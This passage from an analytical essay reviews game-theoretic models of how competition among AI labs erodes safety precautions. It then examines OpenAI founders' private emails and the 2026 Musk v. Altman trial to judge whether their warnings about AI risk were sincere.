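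The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But if it would have won anyway, it has now made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

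*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

If *µ* is at least *en*, they take full precautions.

If two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, a team that drops to 0.79 gains about 0.008 from its better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from the added danger. Each team therefore keeps lowering its safety level until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another such reduction are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had kept full precautions.

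A third team raises the chance of disaster to 67 per cent, and five teams raise it to 80. A team gains the same amount from cutting corners on safety however many rivals it has, but it risks less when it has more of them, because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from its own recklessness.

With *µ* = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
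|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lowering the enmity between teams never increases the risk, but giving them more information generally does, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by skimping on safety. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is ∆/*e* (up to a maximum of 1), where ∆ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.1 therefore takes almost no precautions.

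However, public information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

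### A team that never cuts corners

All the teams in that paper have the same motives, but its simplest case can be extended to include a careful newcomer. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If a third team of the same average ability joins and always takes full precautions, and the other two know this, the original teams' best safety level solves *s* + *s*³/6 = 1/2. This gives about 0.48, so they become slightly less careful. The newcomer wins only when it is far more capable than both of them, which happens about 4 per cent of the time (*s*³/3). The chance of disaster is then 49.9 per cent.

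Adding a careful third team is much better than adding an ordinary one, but hardly better than adding none. The newcomer's caution does almost no good because it makes the newcomer lose the race.

If the careful team has a head start of one point, exactly making up for the point it loses by taking precautions, it wins 60 per cent of the time. The chance of disaster falls to 29 per cent, even though its rivals respond by cutting their safety level to about 0.27. This supports Anthropic's claim that a safety-minded lab has to be near the frontier to do much good. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so they were also more likely than most newcomers to have a head start. But the calculation assumes that the careful team would stay careful if it fell behind, when the temptation to drop precautions is strongest.

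### The most optimistic group decides

Too many groups can be dangerous even when they aren't competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several groups that could each take a step affecting everyone. They all want only the common good, and each relies on its own judgement. The step then happens more often than it should, because only one group has to overestimate its value. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder may be the one who has overvalued the item.

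Suppose the true value of building an AI system is −1, meaning it would do harm. Each group independently estimates this value, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and builds the system if its estimate is above zero. A single group would build by mistake 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one group builds is 29 per cent with two groups, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

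Adding a sixth, more careful group, which builds only if its estimate is above 1, raises the chance that at least one group builds from 58 to 59 per cent. The careful group does little harm, but it can't do any good by holding back, because the others can still build.

In this example the early entrants matter most. A second group adds 13 percentage points, while a tenth adds only 3. By that reckoning OpenAI, founded when DeepMind had few serious rivals, bears more responsibility than xAI, founded eight years later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a count of 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most presumably had far too little money to train a frontier model. But if even ten had enough, the founders have a point when they say that someone was going to build the technology.

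*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that good intentions do not protect frontier AI firms from the curse. Even completely sincere founders could therefore collectively build something that most of them would have been right not to build.

The example assumes that the groups make independent mistakes, but the founders of the frontier labs moved in the same circles and read many of the same arguments. If they all made the same error, five groups would be no more likely to act than one, though none could correct the others.

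Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, which discourages groups from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, replies that they themselves concede that the historical record doesn't support the principle. This is a serious objection to the principle as a general rule, but a weaker one for extinction, because if a past gamble had killed everyone, no one would be here to study the record.

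### When a lead gives room for caution

In *Racing to the precipice*, the competitor with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects the outcome. The race's *decisiveness*, *m*, determines how reliably the better performer wins. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and 88 per cent if *m* is 10.

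More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small lead is worth more. Allowing for luck also changes the result about information. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that, unless the race is highly decisive, states compete less after learning they are far apart, and this outweighs the danger that they drop their precautions after learning they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore usually safer than private knowledge, and the earlier warning against openness rests partly on the assumption that the best team is certain to win. This supports Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside every lab, provided a small lead in AI isn't decisive.

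Another of their results is that the race is more dangerous when the loser can also affect safety. A careful lab doesn't make the world safe by winning if the runner-up can still release something catastrophic.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) also examines the runner-up, using a model in which states can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its risks better. If the states are only moderately hostile to each other, or the runner-up isn't very capable, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the runner-up is close behind, it cuts corners for a chance of winning. A narrow lead over a capable enemy can therefore be more dangerous than a tie, which is worrying for a careful lab trying to stay just ahead of rivals who distrust it.

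People behaved similarly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are modest evidence about what a chief executive would do.

A leading firm may have good reason to slow down even if it cares only about profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities grow while safety knowledge advances at its own fixed pace. If the leader's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Both race when this risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader stops at some distance ahead of safety knowledge until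 either that knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and the firms' expectations of each other affect which one occurs. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can't see each other's capabilities, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds.

### Whether caution spreads to rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to modelling a safety-minded newcomer. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. But "cautious public entry", a government project that puts safety first, can make things better in some circumstances.

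The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of the research, describes the mechanism. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, the others should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it, whether or not they admire it. This differs from Amodei's race to the top, in which rivals copy a good practice to attract staff and customers.

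A private lab that has to raise billions of dollars from investors will find it harder than a government project to convince rivals that it won't speed up, because a government can fund a project that never has to sell anything.

Firms in this model may also race when reaching AGI has negative expected value, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. In Dziuda's words, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms can have a selfish reason to want regulation, since shared limits ease the pressure to sacrifice safety. On this account, a founder could warn about AI, build it and ask for rules without being altruistic or dishonest.

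Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how far one lab's caution would spread. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough *hazard*, the danger that accumulates during development. The threshold is

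*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *κ* how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* the prize's share of everything at stake for the labs. With three labs, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083. If one rule set the pace for every lab, the threshold would be just *r*, which is 33 times lower. Most of the difference comes from the prize. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.

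In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two still use 35 per cent of their computing power for theirs, down from 50 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. It would fall to 6 per cent if all three labs followed the same rule.

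Together these figures imply that an extremely careful newcomer leaves the risk roughly unchanged, as in the extension of *Racing to the precipice*, though Gan doesn't discuss this. A two-lab race has a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, and adding a third lab that does almost no capability research raises it to 57 per cent. If the third lab instead puts 10 per cent of its computing power into capability research, the chance rises to 68 per cent.

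In Gan's model, when one of *N* evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would keep without winning it. Otherwise they speed up. The threshold is 3 times for three labs, 8 times for four and 15 times for five, so each additional lab makes it harder for one lab's caution to spread to the others.

A careful lab could also help by discovering cheaper safety methods and giving them away. In *Racing to the precipice* this would resemble a rise in *µ*, which always lowers the risk. Later models include *risk compensation*, in which competitors respond to a safer technology by taking more chances with it. Stafford and colleagues find that this can weaken or even reverse the benefit when competitors aren't yet using the riskiest technologies. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive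 would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept to the same speed, but they speed up, and it falls only to 66. Most of the benefit remains in Gan's model, so shared safety research looks like one of the better arguments for a careful lab, though it supports doing the research more strongly than adding another competitor.

### Trust and binding agreements

Whether labs can agree to slow down depends partly on what they want. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoners' dilemma, because each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They reason that a state that puts its own survival first and believes superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage should also see that racing risks war with other great powers, loss of control over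 the AI and damage to liberal democracy.

Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Each side should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 4, the game would be a prisoners' dilemma, and each side should race whatever it expected the other to do.

Katzke and Futerman write about states, but the distinction also applies to founders. People who sincerely think a race could kill everyone should prefer joint restraint to winning, but they need to trust their rivals to hold back too. That is harder with more labs. If each rival is 80 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, a lab facing one rival should also hold back. With four rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 41 per cent, and the lab should race if a single defector is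 enough to restart the race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that even an enormous danger does nothing to slow the race. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that enough danger rules out racing. The models differ on whether a firm's restraint changes its own chance of disaster. Waiting gains a firm nothing if a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, but fear of disaster can restrain both firms if waiting reduces the danger or leads the rival to wait too. The first case formalizes the founders' claim that "someone else will do it", and neither model can establish whether that claim is true.

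A binding limit on speed works more reliably than a good example. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to a common pace wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model it lowers the risk somewhat without slowing the race. None of these models includes lobbying, though, and a careful lab that used its position to win a binding agreement could do far more good than one that only held itself back.

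### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured *e*, *µ* or *κ* for the real AI industry. Gan takes the 75 per cent risk of a three-lab race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the numbers as illustrative. If that risk is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. The direction of such results deserves more weight than their size, but even the direction can depend on the assumptions, as it does for the effect of information.

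Most of the models also assume a single race with one prize at the end, whereas real firms release many products, earn money along the way and watch how their rivals' products fare. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), firms earn income in every round, and customers may abandon a firm if they discover that it has ignored safety. That gives a careful firm an advantage, but only for dangers that come to light before it is too late. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that competing firms sometimes delay a release to learn from a rival's experience.

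For the founders' argument, the models' largest omission is uncertainty about whether the new competitor really is careful. A modeller can stipulate that one team takes full precautions and never abandons them, but investors, rivals and the public have to judge this from what a lab does when caution puts it at a disadvantage. If the newcomer turns out to be an ordinary competitor, the relevant result is from *Racing to the precipice*, in which adding a third ordinary team raised the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent.

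## What the founders wrote in private: emails and court evidence

Outsiders usually have to judge how careful an AI lab is from its public statements and conduct. For OpenAI, they can also read several dozen private emails and text messages, most from 2015 to 2019, in which the founders discussed why they were building AI and how to present it.

### How the messages became public

OpenAI published some of these messages in blog posts in March and December 2024. Others come from court filings in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's 2024 suit against OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, combines the two sets and marks which messages OpenAI released.

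Neither side was trying to provide a fair sample of the emails. In its December post, OpenAI (2024) wanted to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, and started in November 2015, when he questioned the non-profit structure. Altman's two most revealing emails are earlier, from May and June of that year, and come from the court filings. OpenAI also made smaller cuts. In January 2018 Brockman suggested the head of the Partnership on AI, an industry body, as a board member, and remarked that Hassabis had created the body "to steal OpenAI's thunder". OpenAI's copy of the email omits the remark, which appears in the compilation's copy.

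Every message in *OpenAI Email Archives* was to or from either Musk or Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI. When Altman or Brockman wrote to Musk about the danger of AI, they were writing to someone who was already alarmed about it and who gave the lab about $38 million. Their private alarm is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be in a letter to a friend with no money to give. The most useful messages are those in which the writer's worry was likely to annoy Musk.

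The founders also kept some things out of writing. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware, but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

The case provides no comparable view of the other labs. Hassabis appears only in his rivals' descriptions, and Anthropic was founded two years after most of these messages were written.

### A lab first, then a letter

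On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, might begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, the researchers would get "startup-like compensation if it works", and the project would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the court's copy of both emails.

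Altman's email contains the first premise of the counterfactual argument, that nobody can stop AI, more than six months before OpenAI opened. People don't usually wonder whether they can stop something unless they see a reason to stop it, and Altman had warned about AI in public that February. The email is therefore evidence that he sincerely believed AI was dangerous, but it does much less to justify building it. Altman gave no reason to think that Google would be careless or that a Y Combinator project would be safer. He considered stopping AI altogether, but not slowing it down or approaching Google. He went from saying that nobody could stop AI to proposing to build it first in three sentences, which could be motivated reasoning, although few people set out a full argument in a short email.

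A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a plan. The lab's mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, which seemed to him the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the lab: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Moskovitz and Altman. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide".

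Altman and Musk had evidently also discussed an open letter about regulation. Altman advised waiting until the lab was under way, then releasing the letter with a message that began "now that we are doing this" and went on to the constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off the letter and suspected that more people would support it once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

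Of these messages, this one most clearly supports the view that the warnings were strategic rhetoric, since Altman was timing a warning for effect. The lab would also come first, so it would already have a stake in the rules when its founder called for them. But nobody was close to AGI in 2015, so waiting a few months did little harm, and people may listen more to a builder who asks for limits on his own work than to a bystander. The email strongly suggests that Altman thought about how people would receive a warning, but it gives little reason to think he didn't believe it.

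That November he proposed that the lab's bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that researchers' employment contracts refer to this rule. He would have had little reason to suggest this privately if he wanted safety only as advertising. The check was still modest, because the board would consist of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board itself elected.

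As the launch approached, the founders wrote more about recruitment. Brockman wanted to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", and added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us". He told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He also promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. On 8 December he wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

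OpenAI's founding announcement was a recruiting document as well as a statement of purpose. The founders didn't expect to match their rivals' salaries, so in their drafts they admitted that the pay was low and told researchers that "the goal and the structure are right". On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counter-offers to the whole team. He said people were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side, but he also asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

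OpenAI's openness was partly a way to attract recruits. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court copy, warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the risk to the world. The correspondent cited an essay about a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sutskever explained to the other founders that published research could help someone unscrupulous, with enough hardware, to build an unsafe system before anyone built a safe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

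Sutskever had no obvious reason to feign a worry about hard takeoff to his co-founders, so the exchange suggests he was sincere. It also shows the founders using openness to attract staff. They were willing to disclose part of the plan. In March, Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker that admitted OpenAI might later hold back "a potentially dangerous technology" but didn't mention recruitment.

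### DeepMind and Larry Page

In February 2016 Musk estimated that DeepMind had probably more than a 10 per cent chance of creating what he called "a deep mind" within two or three years. He told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In several of the race models, a competitor that thinks it is behind takes more risks, so a founder who deliberately overestimates his rivals could make the race more dangerous.

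Two days later Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new researchers. Musk told him to offer more:

- Without the best people in the world, OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".
- DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".
- If DeepMind won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be "really bad news".

The email was internal, and Musk had no need to impress an employee with his stress, so his fear looks real. But he was afraid that DeepMind would control AGI, whereas the Statement on AI Risk concerns AI that kills everyone, no matter who owns it. Fear of a rival's control is a reason to build faster in a way that fear of extinction isn't. The email is therefore evidence that he sincerely feared a rival's control and, at most, that his reasoning about extinction was motivated. When Mark Zuckerberg called his fears "hysterical" that April, Musk again described OpenAI as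 a way to keep AI from "any one company or person".

At the 2026 trial, Musk traced OpenAI to his falling-out with Larry Page. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), he said he conceived of the lab as a counterweight to DeepMind after realising that Page, then a close friend, wasn't worried enough about the risks. He told the court that AI "could also kill everyone". AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) reports that he also complained that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", with nothing to balance it.

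The emails support the fear of Google better than they support the story about Page. Where the text isn't blacked out, the messages in the compilation discuss DeepMind and Hassabis but never mention Page by name. The New York Times history places Musk and Page's famous argument at a party in July 2015. Altman had already proposed a rival to Google in May, and Musk had agreed to an outline of it in June, so the plan can't have begun with the argument at the party. The two friends may well have argued earlier, though, and Page's attitude may have helped to persuade Musk.

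### "Honest Thoughts"

By the summer of 2017 the founders needed far more money. Sutskever thought faster hardware was bringing AGI within reach, perhaps for less than $10 billion in equipment. He wrote that with enough funding they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". On 13 July Brockman reported that Musk doubted whether a non-profit was still the right structure. Eight days later Musk sent round an article on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with the comment "Maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit starting in 2018 and a government project later.

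Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people in the labs now cite China as a justification, although they didn't when OpenAI began. In these emails, that justification first appears nineteen months after the launch, in support of a change that Musk already favoured. Adding reasons for something one already favours is typical of motivated reasoning, even if the new reason is a good one.

The founders then argued over who would control the new company. OpenAI has accused Musk of demanding a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk wrote in September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would "change quickly", leaving him with about a quarter of the influence on a sixteen-person board. According to Zilis, Brockman and Sutskever's only non-negotiable condition was that no single person should have absolute control of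 AGI.

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts" on behalf of himself and Brockman. They reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they told Musk it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they replied that he had shown during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him.

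They also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" His stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and they couldn't see why the title mattered so much to him.

The two then criticized their own conduct, writing that they had "allowed the idea of financial return" within a few years to drive their decisions. They believed they might be deciding the future of the world, and by their account they had nearly given Musk control of it, partly because their own equity seemed good enough that they hadn't pressed him about control. They had also avoided thinking seriously about what would follow if they succeeded, because it felt hubristic.

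They also risked losing Musk's funding by sending the email. They wrote that they had kept quiet earlier for fear of losing him as a partner, and he replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He refused to keep funding OpenAI until they had made a firm commitment to stay. Unlike most of the messages, this one raised a danger that their donor didn't want to hear about, so their worry about control was evidently sincere.

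The argument had a good effect, at least for a while, because Musk didn't get control. But it weakens the third premise of the founders' case, that their own group is the careful one. OpenAI existed to keep the wrong person from ending up in charge of AGI. Within two years, two of its founders suspected that one of its co-chairs was the wrong person, and they weren't sure about the other.

Altman replied, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and ignored the questions about his motives. OpenAI's post dates this email to 2:17 that afternoon, the same time as Musk's first angry reply, but a court copy on Internal Tech Emails dates it to the next morning. Zilis told Musk on 22 September that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, had found their messages "childish at times", and wanted ten days away to decide whether to keep working with them. This is her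 summary for Musk, and Altman may have been trying to calm a donor who had just threatened to leave.

### "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground"

On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman sent a long reply that evening in which he argued for expanding the lab and wrote, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he said, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a non-profit, put more effort into safety, give governments advice they could trust, and "be perceived" as a public good that kept other labs honest.

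On safety, he said they should do real work and not settle for the "fig leaf" that Musk had seen at other institutions. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he said. He wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan meaning that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war. He said they were trying to build safe AGI but were "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

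Brockman's email contains evidence both for people who think the warnings are marketing and for people who think they are sincere. The first group can point to "tool", "communicate" and "be perceived", and the second to the plain sentence about everyone dying. Brockman believed that OpenAI's principles were correct and that people would trust and join it because of them, which isn't dishonest. The difficulty comes when keeping the principle conflicts with keeping the reputation for it, and we can't tell from the email which he would choose.

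He also had to persuade Musk, who had just threatened to let his involvement "drop to near zero" if nothing changed. That is a reason to discount the noble passages a little. But they weren't an obvious way to win Musk over, because Musk was demanding "immediate and dramatic action" against Google and Brockman was telling him there were races that OpenAI should be willing to lose. On balance, the passage suggests a sincere belief about extinction and a strategic interest in being known for it.

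In the race models, teams that mind losing less take fewer risks. "Better red than dead" is a promise not to mind losing too much, the opposite of Musk's attitude to DeepMind in 2016. The promise soon became public. In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, under which the lab would "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that came close to AGI before it did. Founders who expect to publish a private commitment are at least not planning to abandon it immediately.

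Elsewhere in the email, Brockman was much less cautious. He planned to expand OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and to build a "massive AI data center". He also wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, which would have been early 2021. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science was still saying that nobody there had a plan for superintelligence. Brockman's forecast made building AGI look much safer than it was and made OpenAI look like the right group to do it, so it is good evidence of motivated reasoning.

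The objection that a careful lab might speed up its rivals also came up that night. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that a lab too small to compete with Google, but still publishing its research, might "be making things worse" by helping Google for free. If so, the fifth premise of the counterfactual argument would be false. Karpathy thought the most promising answer was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, whose revenue could pay for AI research on Google's scale, though his warning could also be a reason for OpenAI to publish less or close. Musk forwarded the message, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". He left OpenAI's board in February.

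That spring, OpenAI's system for playing the video game *Dota 2* improved sharply. After speaking to Altman, Zilis told Musk that people inside the company were worried that AGI might come sooner than they had thought. In the same update, she said that Altman wanted to start moving on the first round of investment within four to six weeks. Neither Zilis nor Musk remarked on the combination of alarm about faster progress and a plan to fund more of it, which the counterfactual argument allows.

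Brockman's first condition for the moral high ground was that OpenAI should try to stay a non-profit. Thirteen months later, in March 2019, Altman sent Musk the announcement of a for-profit arm that the non-profit would control, with Altman as its chief executive. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI said in the announcement that it had been unable to raise enough as a non-profit. This explanation is probably true, since Musk had told the founders the previous December that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Musk later sued over whether the mission had survived the change.

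### A trial about OpenAI, without extinction

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying promises to keep OpenAI a non-profit. OpenAI accused Musk, who now ran xAI, of trying to damage a competitor.

Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, as an expert witness. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude his testimony, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" with "speculative" and "alarmist" views, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court after its CEO co-signed*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noted that Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 Statement. Lawyers try to exclude damaging witnesses whatever their clients believe, so the motion is weak evidence of Altman's own views, but better evidence that OpenAI would disown a warning its chief executive had endorsed when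 that warning became a legal problem.

On 30 April, before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that jurors should hear about extinction. "We all could die because of AI," he said. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, but said Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible. She accepted that there were risks, but the legal claims concerned a charitable trust, and "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off with all the Terminator talk* also quotes her: "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case."

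She then said that, "despite these risks", Musk was himself "creating a company that is in the exact same space", according to AP's report from Oakland. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die as a result* also has "creating", and reports that she called the situation ironic. NTD has "eviscerating a company" instead, which would make the comment about Musk's attack on OpenAI rather than about xAI. NTD's version is probably a mishearing, because "creating" makes far better sense after "despite these risks" and the same NTD article gets the judge's surname wrong. Both NTD and TechRadar report that she added that some people wouldn't want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands.

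Her remark sums up the paradox of founders who fear AI and still build it, but she made it as an aside to lawyers and made no finding about Musk's motives. A defender of Musk could give the usual answer, that he built xAI because he thought AI was coming anyway.

The jury still heard about the dangers of AI. Musk testified that he had "extreme concerns" about AI and expected it to be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. Russell told jurors about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. Russell charged Musk's side $5,000 an hour, but he had already been making this argument for years without that fee.

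Musk was less attached to a non-profit structure than his testimony implies. He testified that he could have made OpenAI a for-profit company and "deliberately chose" not to, "for the public good". But in November 2015 he had told Altman by email that the proposed structure didn't seem optimal and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). His suggestion still included a charity, and he funded the non-profit generously.

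Brockman testified that OpenAI's mission had always been his "No. 1 goal". But in the 2017 email "Honest Thoughts", he and Sutskever had confessed to letting money drive their decisions. He may have meant that the mission always came first in principle, but he knew in 2017 that it hadn't always come first in practice. The email better supports his recollection that Musk said "people needed to know he was in charge", since it contains nearly the same explanation.

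An AP account published before Altman testified describes both him and Musk as wanting to develop AGI safely for humanity, without any one person controlling it. Each camp said the other man had sought control. The private record gives some support to both accusations, since Brockman and Sutskever had directly accused Musk of seeking control and had asked Altman why the top job mattered so much to him.

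### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the final decision was the judge's, and she adopted it. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed in 2024. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for his three claims, and the jury found that any harm to him came before those dates.

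Musk said he had grasped the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but his emails show that he knew about the for-profit arm in March 2019. When Altman sent him the announcement of the arm that month, Musk replied by asking OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in it.

Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). They never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their founding promises. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt nevertheless said the verdict confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and Musk said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but neither conclusion follows from a finding about filing dates.

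Musk promised to appeal, but he first needed a final judgment because other parts of the case were still open. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter one for the claims he had lost. When Mondaq reviewed the case after 10 August, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Reports that xAI went to the appeal court in July concern a separate suit over trade secrets, which Blumberg describes in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on as Apple secrets fight revs up*. In the original case, the judge had by then appointed a mediator. According to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*, what remained were Musk's claims that OpenAI had broken competition law and Altman's counterclaims that Musk had harassed the company.

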